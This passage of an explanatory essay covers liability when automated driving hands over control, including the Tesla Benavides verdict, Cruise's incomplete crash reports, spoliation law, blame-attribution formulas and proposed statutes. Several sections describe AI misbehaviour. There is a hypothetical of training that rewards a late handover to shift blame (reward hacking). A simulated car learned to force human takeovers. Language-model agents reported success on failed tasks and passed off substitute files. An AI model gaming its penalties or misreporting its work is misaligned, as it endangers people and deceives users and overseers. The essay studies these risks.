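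Tesla's objection has some merit. Whether the company searched its servers properly in 2021 or later doesn't affect whether the design was safe in 2019. But jurors need to know why some evidence had to be reconstructed, and how a company handles evidence may affect how much they trust the rest of its account. It isn't clear from the verdict how much this evidence mattered. If it raised Tesla's share of fault or the punitive damages, the discovery of the missing data cost Tesla far more than the judge's order to reimburse costs.

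Bloom rejected Tesla's request in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

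The fullest argument for Tesla from outside the company is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined. According to the brief, the plaintiffs' case depended on three missing features:

- software that would have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching
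- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when the manufacturer made it, and the Chamber argues that none of these features was customary in 2019. Braking for obstacles outside the lane could also make a car brake for hazards that aren't there, and another car might then hit it from behind. A driver who is steering and pressing the accelerator would not expect the car to take back control. The Chamber says McGee overrode every safety feature.

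The plaintiffs had answered much of this before the trial by pointing to General Motors' road restrictions, the safety features that they said still worked with the accelerator pressed, and McGee's 23 lockouts. The jury accepted enough of their case to hold Tesla partly responsible, and an appeals court normally defers heavily to a jury on disputed facts. Tesla may have a better chance arguing that the law does not allow the claims at all, or that the judge admitted evidence she should have excluded.

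The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, one of the groups behind the brief, represents insurers that write about 63% of US property and casualty insurance. Drivers' insurers would gain from showing the automation was at fault, but their trade association sided with the manufacturer. Insurers cover companies as well as drivers and pay more when juries award more, so they have less reason to prove manufacturers at fault than it seems from a single crash.

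The dispute over punitive damages is more directly about fault shares. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a manufacturer met industry standards, when it took steps to reduce the risk, or when someone else was mainly responsible. If courts accepted the third condition as a rule, pushing the driver's share above 50% would protect a manufacturer from punitive damages. A company would then gain most from a late handover in the cases where punitive damages should discourage it.

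Tesla also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla itself. On that reading, the limit is about $128 million, and the $200 million award is too high. If the cap is instead three times the full $129 million in compensation, the limit is $387 million and the award stands. Under Tesla's reading, a lower share of fault would reduce both the compensation it owes and the cap on punitive damages. At a share of 20% instead of 33%, the compensation would be about $26 million and the cap about $77 million.

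Tesla's motion went further and asked to cap punitive damages at one dollar for each dollar of compensation, and total compensation at $69 million. Together these caps would reduce its bill from $243 million to about $46 million.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a full record of its best-known crash but gave regulators an incomplete account. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it.

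Cruise's early statements to journalists focused on the human driver, who had fled. Its first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. In meetings with officials, Cruise employees played or tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise did not point out the dragging to them. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's leaders had fixated on correcting the impression that their car had caused the accident. The firm blamed poor judgment and leadership, and did not find that the leaders had set out to deceive regulators.

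No logging standard would prevent this kind of selective disclosure. Everything Cruise said about the human driver was true, and that driver did cause the first collision. But Cruise omitted information about the additional injuries that only its own car could have caused.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The state's utilities commission later imposed a $112,500 penalty, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the US Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal that postponed prosecution. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits did it far more harm. General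 Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, though it also cited the expense and growing competition.

Regulators could impose these penalties because they could compare Cruise's reports with its video. They could also stop the company from operating, which a court dividing fault cannot do.

### Why sanctions rarely reach data that never existed

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The duty usually begins when the party is sued or should expect to be, and a manufacturer that receives data from a fatal crash has good reason to expect a lawsuit.

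In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. It applies when a party should have preserved the data but lost them by failing to take reasonable steps, and other evidence cannot restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court may order measures no stronger than necessary to repair the harm. The court may tell jurors to presume that the data were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only if that party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

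In a trade-secrets case against Boeing, a district court gave jurors an adverse-inference instruction because electronic data had gone missing. Boeing challenged the instruction before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2022).

*Benavides* shows how hard it is to obtain the heavier sanctions. Once an expert has recovered data, they no longer count as lost under the rule, and Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent. An order to reimburse costs leaves a company only slightly worse off than if it had handed over the data initially, so it does little to discourage a careless search. The main deterrent is how jurors may react when they hear about the search.

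Courts can be harsher when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. In October 2025, a Florida state judge sanctioned Tesla in a lawsuit over a different fatal crash because it repeatedly failed to hand over records of vehicle tests. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 5,000 pages in March 2025 without the requested test records, then 123,000 pages of test records and related material four days before the hearing. The judge found that Tesla had acted wilfully or with deliberate disregard of two court orders from 2023. *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) quotes the ruling that the format made the records "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

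Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* describes a family, apparently in the same case, asking the court to end the lawsuit in its favour over missing records of underbody impact tests. A later Electrek article attributes the October 2025 sanctions to the judge in *Benavides*, but seems to have confused the two cases. The confusion matters because the state judge, unlike Bloom, found deliberate misconduct.

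Evidence can also be lost when no one is trying to hide it. After a serious crash, an insurer often writes off the car and sells the wreck, along with any data still inside it. The lawyer Mike Nelson therefore advises Tesla owners to ask their insurer to keep the car until they know what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Moore could not have examined McGee's Autopilot computer if it had gone to a scrapyard.

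All of these sanctions apply only to evidence that once existed, because a duty to preserve data doesn't require a manufacturer to create it. If Ford's BlueCruise module had stored 30 seconds of data and Ford had deleted 28 of them after learning of the crash, a court could have punished the deletion. Because Ford designed the module to keep only two seconds, there was no other data to preserve. There is also nothing to preserve for the speed-limit function's status, which no module stored, or for the moment when the car actually gives a warning. A manufacturer is also unlikely to be sanctioned for losing data that a car overwrites within seconds, before anyone can expect a lawsuit.

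An injured person would have difficulty claiming that poor logging was a design defect, because the defect must have caused the injury. A short log doesn't cause a crash, but it makes the cause harder to prove. The malfunction doctrine can help the injured person in some states, though if the driver was distracted, the manufacturer can offer that as another plausible explanation for the crash.

Proof of intent wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose an engineer wrote in an email that the company should keep the buffer short because longer recordings would be useful to claimants. The email might hurt the company in front of a jury and support a claim for punitive damages, but it wouldn't recover the seconds that were never recorded. Unless NHTSA adopts a rule specifying what a car must record, as the NTSB has asked it to, the manufacturer would have broken no recording requirement.

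## Could a learning system come to shift blame without being told to?

In the cases described so far, people decided when the automation would give up control and what the car would record. In principle, software could also learn to shift blame without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour lowers a measured penalty, and if that penalty depends on fault, the system can lower it without becoming safer.

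### How training could favour a late handover

Reinforcement learning for driving usually takes place in a simulator. A scoring program assigns a penalty to each outcome, and the training algorithm makes actions with low penalties more likely. The algorithm uses only the penalties, so it can't distinguish avoiding a crash from having one that the scoring program attributes to someone else. The software could therefore learn to shift blame without any concept of blame.

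In an invented example, a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and its automation can either keep braking or hand over control one second before impact. If it keeps braking, there is a 30% chance of a crash, and the scoring program gives a penalty of 100 for a crash under automation. Handing over raises that chance to 45%, but the penalty for a crash under human control is only 10.

| | Keep braking | Hand over |
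|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 30% | 45% |
| Charge for a crash | 100 | 10 |
| Expected cost | 30 | 4.5 |
| Expected cost if a crash within ten seconds of a handover costs 100 | 30 | 45 |

Training selects the handover because its average penalty is 4.5, compared with 30 for braking, although it causes 15 more crashes in every 100 such emergencies. If the program applies the full penalty of 100 to any crash within ten seconds of a handover, the average penalty for handing over rises to 45 and the automation learns to brake. A partial penalty would also work if it were above about 67, because 45% of 67 is about 30. The arithmetic is the same as for the manufacturer's bill, but here nobody has to do the calculation or put it in writing.

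The full charge doesn't discourage useful handovers. If an alert driver would crash only 20% of the time, the average charge for handing over would be 20, and the automation would learn to do it. The automation might also learn to hand over 11 seconds before a possible crash to escape the charge. That would give the driver time to react, but a car that hands over at every slight risk isn't much use.

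In this example, the software could learn the cheap option before an engineer noticed the danger. After about 13 tries of each action, the difference in average cost would typically be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The difference in crash rates would take about 80 tries of each to reach that threshold.

A known programming error has a similar effect. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for learning algorithms, includes a task in which the software can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the task early. Many programs that learn by imitation wrongly give the end of a task a value of zero. If every further step has a negative value, the software becomes biased towards ending the task early, whatever its goal. A driving system could learn to give up control for the same reason if doing so stopped its penalties from accumulating.

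### How close known driving systems come

A driving system could learn to shift blame in this way only if:

- it can trigger handovers or affect the crash record
- fault affects its training score, either directly or through a proxy such as a count of at-fault crashes
- emergencies are frequent enough in training for it to learn from them

Fault already affects the scores that researchers use to evaluate planners, the software that decides where a self-driving car should go. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan benchmark penalises a planner for a crash only when its car "could be responsible for the collision", for example because it hit a stopped vehicle or one ahead of it. *FlowR2A* (2026) explains that in a related benchmark, NAVSIM, a collision with another road user reduces the whole score to zero only if the car is at fault.

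These rules make sense because simulated traffic often replays recordings of real drivers, which can't react when the tested car does something different, so some collisions are unavoidable. But researchers also train planners on such scores. The training score in *iPad* (2025) excludes collisions that aren't the car's fault. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) assigns fault during training from the cars' relative positions. The reinforcement-learning planner in *CaRL* (2025) is not penalized for a collision if its car is stationary.

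A planner could therefore reduce its penalty by being stationary at the moment of impact, even if it had stopped somewhere dangerous. The rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) partly prevent this by always holding the car at fault for a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian.

A planner could also avoid fault by braking so sharply that the car behind can't stop. *AETHER* (2026) reports 200 collisions with other vehicles, across four planners, in which the planner was not at fault. Of these, 98% were rear-end collisions, but the planner's car had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared in the previous two seconds in only 6% of them. When the simulated traffic could react, collisions of this kind fell by 0.28 per run, so most of them probably happened because recorded cars couldn't brake. This is only weak evidence about planners trained on fault-based scores,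 because at least one of the four, TransFuser, learned by imitation.

There is better evidence that training on a score can worsen behaviour that the score leaves out. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined a version of the NAVSIM score that gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of routes that were nearly identical except that one in each pair went the wrong way, for 8.8 metres on average. The scores within a pair differed by about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

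Zhu and colleagues then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. One version of the ReCogDrive planner raised its score from 0.863 to 0.905, while its compliance with the driving direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967. But another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so training on an incomplete score doesn't always make behaviour worse. None of these planners could hand control to a human.

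The closest evidence about handovers comes from a simulator in which a human supervised a learning car and could take over at any time. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, found that if the car was not penalized for takeovers, it could learn to "abuse human intervention". For example, it might drive off the road when near the edge, forcing the human to take over. Software trained this way failed when it had to drive alone.

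Li and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty at the start of each takeover. The penalty was zero if the car and the human chose the same action, and rose to two if they chose opposite ones. A fixed penalty of one worked less well, because humans react late and it could fall on a car that had already started to correct itself. Before this change, the car had learned to cause takeovers because they carried no penalty, which is the main step in the invented case. It wasn't shifting blame, though, since its training involved no measure of fault.

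Penalties can have side effects too. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which builds on the same method, two imitation-trained systems had few safety violations mainly because they barely moved. Similarly, a very high penalty for handovers could teach a car to keep control when it should hand over.

Emergencies are rare on real roads, but a simulator can produce as many as training requires. Software could learn to hand over control late in a simulator only if the simulation also included a human who takes over and a lower penalty for crashes after the handover. A company could create that lower penalty by accident, for instance by training on internal crash statistics that leave out crashes after the software disengages.

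Research papers on learned driving do not appear to report any system that learned to shift blame. The published systems described here meet some of the conditions, but none meets all. Manufacturers disclose little about how they train the software in cars on sale, so there is no good public evidence on whether that software has learned to shift blame.

### Defining safe driving as blameless driving

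Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, deliberately based a definition of safety on blame. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. Under RSS, a safe car may be involved in crashes but must never cause one. It must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must be careful where visibility is limited. It must also avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another.

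The core rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds, then brakes at b_min. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

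Suppose both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must stay at least 69 metres behind, or 118 metres if the front car is stationary. A car that gets too close must start braking within its response time. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) restates the rule for blame as holding a car responsible if it broke the policy at any time between the start of the danger and the crash.

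This rule would make a last-second abort much less useful for shifting blame. With these values, the car in the running example would come too close about 4.2 seconds before reaching the stationary vehicle, and would have to be braking within half a second. By the time the automation aborted, it would already have broken the rule. But RSS treats each car as a single agent, so a court would still have to decide how to divide responsibility between the automation and the driver.

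Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that a car will never crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) makes the same point. Road testing can't provide a guarantee either. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the company would have to start again after changing the software. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can prove that there will be no crashes if every road user follows their rules and assumptions.

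If b_max, the front car's assumed maximum braking, is 6 m/s² instead of 8, the minimum distance falls from 69 to 53 metres. A car following at 53 metres would then obey the rule even though it might hit a front car that brakes at 8 m/s². Manufacturers have a reason to prefer the lower value because their cars could follow more closely without becoming responsible for more crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the formula's values.

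Others have found gaps in the formal argument. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model, points out that the model's responsibility principles have no formal definition, so the argument that a car satisfies them isn't a rigorous proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly notes that nobody can derive the rules' logical consequences without a version of them in formal logic. The 2018 verification paper notes that delays could lead two cars to identify different moments as the start of the danger. It also leaves open whether every crash has at least one responsible party. If some crashes have none, a system trained only to avoid responsibility would have no incentive to prevent them.

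### Dividing blame by formula

Computer scientists have studied how to divide blame when several agents contribute to a bad outcome. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) measure total blame as the difference between the result the agents achieved and the best they could have achieved together, then compare ways of dividing it among them.

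The best-known method is the Shapley value. It corrects the agents' behaviour one at a time, records how much each correction improves the result, and averages these improvements over every possible order. This method can reward a harmful handover, as it does in the invented case if we add that an attentive driver could steer around the lorry.

| Chance of a crash | Inattentive driver | Attentive driver |
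|---|---|---|
| Automation keeps braking | 30% | 25% |
| Automation hands over | 45% | 5% |

The driver is inattentive, so the automation should brake. If it does, correcting its behaviour first does not reduce the risk. Correcting the driver first lowers the risk to 25%, and switching the automation from braking to a handover then lowers it by another 20 percentage points. The automation's blame is the average of its two reductions, 0 and 20, which is 10.

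If the automation hands over instead, correcting it first lowers the risk by 15 points, from 45% to 30%. But if the driver is corrected first, the risk falls to 5%, and correcting the automation afterward doesn't lower it further. The automation's blame is therefore 7.5, the average of 15 and 0. The handover makes a crash more likely but reduces the automation's blame, because handing over would have been the right choice with an ideal driver.

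The next table compares this method with two others. Marginal contribution assigns each party blame for the improvement it could have made alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed average participation as a compromise.

| Method | Blame if the automation brakes | Blame if it hands over |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Automation 10, driver 15 | Automation 7.5, driver 32.5 |
| Marginal contribution | Automation 0, driver 5 | Automation 15, driver 40 |
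| Average participation | Automation 4.2, driver 5.8 | Automation 11.7, driver 20 |

Marginal contribution and average participation both give the automation a reason to brake, but the blame they assign doesn't add up to the avoidable risk. That risk is 25 points if the automation brakes and 40 if it hands over. Marginal contribution assigns a total of only 5 points in the first case and 55 in the second. Average participation never assigns more than the avoidable risk, but it leaves some blame unassigned.

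Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable because no method can always assign all the blame, treat equal contributors equally, spare those who couldn't have helped, and also never blame an agent more for improving the result. They also tested a simulated supervisor that could override another agent. Under the Shapley value, the supervisor's blame wasn't lowest when it had an accurate model of the other agent's behaviour. Comparative fault also divides the whole loss, so it may face the same trade-off, although juries don't follow a formula.

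When it is unclear what the agents did, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each one the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, so that nobody receives more blame just because their behaviour is partly unknown. That protects innocent people, but a manufacturer that controls the crash record could reduce its own blame by recording less.

The definition of a cause also affects how much responsibility each agent is assigned. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) corrected problems with a standard definition and tested the effect in a card game. The largest total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method.

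In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) use the Shapley value to assign responsibility for a crash between two automated cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, one car has a 20% chance of failing to stop and the other a 60% chance. If neither brakes and they crash, the car more likely to stop when braking receives a responsibility value of 0.64 and the other receives 0.24. If both brake, neither is responsible for a crash.

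That gives both cars a reason to brake, but it could also discourage better brakes. If the car with better brakes also had a 60% chance of failing to stop, its responsibility for not braking would fall by half, to 0.32. Mu and Najib then calculate how agents would behave if they weighed responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey. Training a car on both would make fault a direct part of its score.

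Other definitions of responsibility create different gaps. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), an agent is responsible only if it had a sure way to prevent the outcome. In the last second of the invented case, neither the automation nor the driver has one, so neither would be responsible unless the definition also covered earlier choices. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (2022) discusses a related problem, in which an agent behaves badly at first and optimally afterwards. Di and colleagues found that an earlier formula for comparative fault could assign the larger share of fault to the more careful party when both had exceeded the required standard of care.

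### AI agents that hide their own failures

Driving software normally can't write the crash record, but an AI agent built on a language model often writes the only account of its work that the user reads. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents admit failure. They gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, for example because a file-reading tool was broken or a document didn't exist. The instructions never encouraged the agents to lie.

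An agent counted as deceptive if its final report indicated success when its actions had failed. When the agents couldn't open a file, they failed to report this in between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi-k2) of cases. In another task, the required file was unreadable but a similar one was available. GLM-4.5 used the similar file without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents created a file and presented it as the one they had failed to download. Instructions designed to reduce the deception had a limited effect.

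These are failures of honesty, but they may not be attempts to avoid blame. The definition doesn't require intent, and Guo and colleagues describe the behaviour as emergent rather than learned for a malicious purpose. They found that strict answer formats made it more frequent, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer leaves little room to report a problem. GPT-5, one of the models tested, also judged the results. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

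The experiment also didn't examine how the models were trained. If human or automated graders can't see the work behind a report and reward it for looking complete, training could favour hiding failures, just as it favours the handover in the invented case. But the agents in these tests hid that anything had gone wrong and didn't blame anyone else, so their behaviour is closer to selective logging than to a late handover.

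### When an approval request works like a handover

Many agents can ask a person for approval before actions such as deleting files or making a payment. If the person agrees and the action causes harm, the record will show "approved by user". Like "driver in control", that entry is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the person was at fault unless they had enough time and information to make a real decision.

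Approval can also become a habit. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust automated decisions even when other evidence contradicts them. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot towards a blocked exit instead of taking a marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may likewise stop reading them carefully.

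Htin argues that a human who can't effectively oversee a system becomes a "liability sponge", much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zone. Avery's bail experiment supports part of this, because participants blamed the judge more when the advice came from an AI.

Training could make this worse if a developer's scoring program penalizes an agent for harmful actions it takes alone, but not for those a person approved. The agent could then reduce its penalties by asking for approval instead of checking its own work. It might also learn to describe risky actions in reassuring terms, because a refusal would stop it from finishing the task. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Htin reports that this has happened.

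Approval requests have an important advantage over late handovers because a person who is unsure can usually refuse, and then nothing happens. A driver who receives control one second before impact cannot safely decline it. The advantage disappears if the request leaves out the main risk or if delay would itself cause harm.

Htin suggests making people do some of the thinking before they see the system's answer. A judge might have to enter their own reasons before seeing a risk score, then reconcile any difference. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an approval request that shows the exact action, what the agent failed to check and whether the action can be undone. This information should come from the system's records where possible, because an agent that hides its failures in a final report might also leave them out of an approval request.

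## Which liability rules would remove the reward for a late handover?

A late handover saves a manufacturer money only if the amount it owes depends on who was in control at impact. Lawmakers can weaken that link by keeping responsibility with the automation for a while after a handover, or by not letting the manufacturer benefit from the driver's inattention. They can also make defects easier to prove, or make the manufacturer pay no matter who was at fault. Each of these rules gives companies something new to manipulate, but some of those manipulations would cost more than they save.

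### Ten seconds before the driver becomes responsible

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a new legal category, the "computer driver". If the automation drove less carefully than a reasonable human would have, an injured person could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The court could then ask, for example, whether the car ran a red light, instead of searching the software for a defect. The law professor Mindy Duffourc points to the same gap in product law, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Products with AI in them now behave, but the law can hold only people and companies to standards of behaviour.

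Widen and Koopman keep comparative fault, so they need a rule for handovers. In AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*, Koopman explains that the computer driver has the duty of care while it is steering. The duty can return to the human if the computer requests a takeover or the human ignores warnings from the driver monitoring system, but in both cases the human first has ten seconds to regain control. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) offers a draft statute that would bar courts from assigning the human any comparative fault for a set part of the takeover.

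At 100 km/h, a car covers 278 metres in ten seconds. The automation in the running example gave up control 28 metres from the stationary vehicle, so it would have had to hand over 250 metres earlier to pass on the duty before impact.

At Level 2, the ten seconds would achieve little on their own, because the driver's carelessness comes before the handover. The proposal solves this by giving the computer driver the duty during that earlier period too. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) includes a "supervisory" mode for driving that humans and computers share. The framework covers both Level 2 and Level 3, according to Safe Autonomy's *Defining a Computer Driver for Automated Vehicle Accountability* (2023).

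The human still has some responsibility. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) lists an obligation to intervene when a person could reasonably be expected to know that they should. A jury could therefore still blame the driver in the running example for doing nothing as the car approached the stationary vehicle. But the abort would not add to that blame, so the manufacturer would gain nothing from it.

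A statute would have to define when the ten-second protected period starts and ends. In the Xiaomi crash in China, the driver took over about a second after the warning, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds later. If taking over ended the protected period, a driver who reacted quickly would lose protection that a driver who did nothing would keep. The period should start at the warning and last the full ten seconds, however soon the driver responds.

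The BlueCruise crash in San Antonio is a harder case because who had the duty at impact depends on what counts as ignoring a warning. The car gave attention alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. If the driver ignored the first, the duty passed to him 19 seconds before the crash. If he responded and then looked away again, only the second alert counts, and Ford's computer driver still had the duty at impact.

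A manufacturer could exploit this by making its monitor warn drivers constantly while the car continues at full speed. Each ignored warning would then transfer responsibility to the driver without making anyone safer. Koopman advises designing Level 2 cars to drive more cautiously when the driver is inattentive and to stop if the driver doesn't respond. As a remedy, a statute could let the duty pass to the driver only if the car had done so.

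The ten-second rule would not make a manufacturer pay for every crash within ten seconds of a warning. The computer driver must also have been negligent, and it wasn't if no reasonable driver could have avoided the crash. This requirement matters because manufacturers can object that a ten-second warning is often impossible. In the Philadelphia crash, the shape of the road let the driver see the stopped car for only about five seconds.

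The ten-second period may also be too short. In Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman ask whether a reasonable driver might be unable to take over in that time because the car had already put them in an "unrecoverable position". Treating ten seconds as a minimum would deal with such cases but make the rule less certain.

Overrides also need a rule. Making Tesla responsible for the ten seconds after the driver in the Katy crash fully pressed the accelerator would be hard to defend. But if any touch of the controls immediately transferred the duty to the driver, a manufacturer could set the override threshold so low that a startled driver would trigger it. A court could instead ask whether the driver's input caused the crash or was a response to danger that the automation had created.

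### Treating inattention as a defect

In April 2026, Koopman went further and proposed, in *A Simple Rule for Level 2++ Safety Accountability*, treating crashes that result from non-malicious driver inattention as product defects. "Level 2++" is an informal name for systems that do most of the driving while a human supervises. In January 2026, a UN working group endorsed rules that allow such systems to do more in Europe, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a road-safety group. In *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe*, ETSC objects that the car takes over more of the driving while the driver remains legally responsible.

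The inattention rule targets the manufacturer's best argument at Level 2, that the driver should have been watching. In the running example, the driver's failure to notice the stationary vehicle would be evidence of a defect, and the last-second abort would be irrelevant. But the *Benavides* jury held Tesla partly responsible and still assigned the driver 67% of the fault. To remove the reward, the rule would also have to stop the driver's inattention from reducing the manufacturer's share.

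This rule would also give manufacturers a reason to want their monitoring data to show an attentive driver, because the presumption would then not apply. At present, such a record mostly helps the driver. In Philadelphia, Ford's system rated the driver attentive with high confidence while she was probably using her phone. A company whose monitor often misses distraction would have many records like this, so courts would have to look at the underlying images and not just the rating.

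The exception for malice would also cause disputes. Koopman lists ways people fool monitoring systems, including putting weights on the steering wheel and holding phones above it. If the Philadelphia driver was holding her phone above the wheel, she may have been trying to fool the camera or may just have found it convenient. She was also probably drunk, and some people plan to let the automation drive them home after drinking. Unless the statute defines malice narrowly, manufacturers will argue that cases like hers fall outside the rule.

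Many in the industry think the driver is the main cause of these crashes. Automotive Testing Technology International's *As the ‘pilot error’ defense comes to an end* makes this case about a crash in which the NTSB faulted the driver for being distracted, relying too much on the automation and using it where it wasn't designed to work. It asks how the manufacturer could then be responsible for most of the root causes.

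The manufacturer could have prevented some driver mistakes with road restrictions or better monitoring. Over-reliance is harder to prevent, and Koopman argues that telling people to pay attention has little effect. The case for holding the manufacturer liable is weaker when a driver does something that no affordable monitor could detect. The manufacturer would then pay for a crash it could not have prevented, unless it withdrew the feature or raised its price.

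### What German, British and American statutes do

Germany's Road Traffic Act already has a rule for Level 3 handovers. The driver may look away from the road while the automation is driving, but must stay alert enough to take over. The driver must take over without undue delay when the system signals a handover, or when obvious circumstances show that the automation can no longer work as intended. The system must give the signal with enough time in reserve. The Act sets no minimum number of seconds, which avoids an arbitrary cut-off but leaves the parties to argue about how much time is enough.

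Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, in *Automated Vehicles and Third-Party Liability*, explain that the German rules focus on the driver and the car's keeper, usually its owner. The keeper is strictly liable to people the car injures, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The driver is also liable unless they can disprove fault. An injured bystander therefore receives compensation whatever the log shows about who was in control. The Act limits the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if use of the automation caused the harm.

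After the insurer pays for an accident, the manufacturer pays only if the insurer claims the money back from it. *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles* argues that insurers are unlikely to do this consistently. They may lack the engineering knowledge to do so, and shifting the cost of accidents to manufacturers across the whole market would shrink their own business. The article proposes making it easier to prove a defect.

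When insurers pursue fewer cases, the reward for shifting blame falls, but the reward for safety falls by the same proportion. If insurers pursued one case in ten, the late handover in the earlier worked example would save the manufacturer $360 per car a year instead of $3,600, and the $400 brake upgrade would save it $60 instead of $600.

The UK's scheme is more explicit. The Scottish Law Commission and its English counterpart recommended new legal roles, which the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted. They include a company responsible for a self-driving car and a "user-in-charge", who sits in the driving seat but doesn't drive. If the car needs the user to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and keep driving safely until a transition period ends. That period must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must be able to deal with a user who doesn't respond.

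Until the period ends, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays for accidents that the car wholly or partly caused while driving itself, then claims against whoever was responsible. This scheme would probably still cover a crash if the car stopped driving itself one second before impact, because its earlier driving had helped to cause the crash. The 2024 Act also makes it an offence for the company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's.

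Most of the 2024 Act needs further regulations before it takes effect. As of June 2025, the government planned to allow pilots of taxi-like services from spring 2026 and to finish implementing the Act in the second half of 2027.

Neither country's handover rules cover Level 2. A manufacturer can therefore avoid them by calling its system driver assistance, even if the car does nearly all the driving. Koopman calls a similar gap in US state laws the "Level 2 loophole". Closing the loophole would require a definition based on what the car does, such as steering for more than a few seconds at a time, rather than on what the manufacturer intends.

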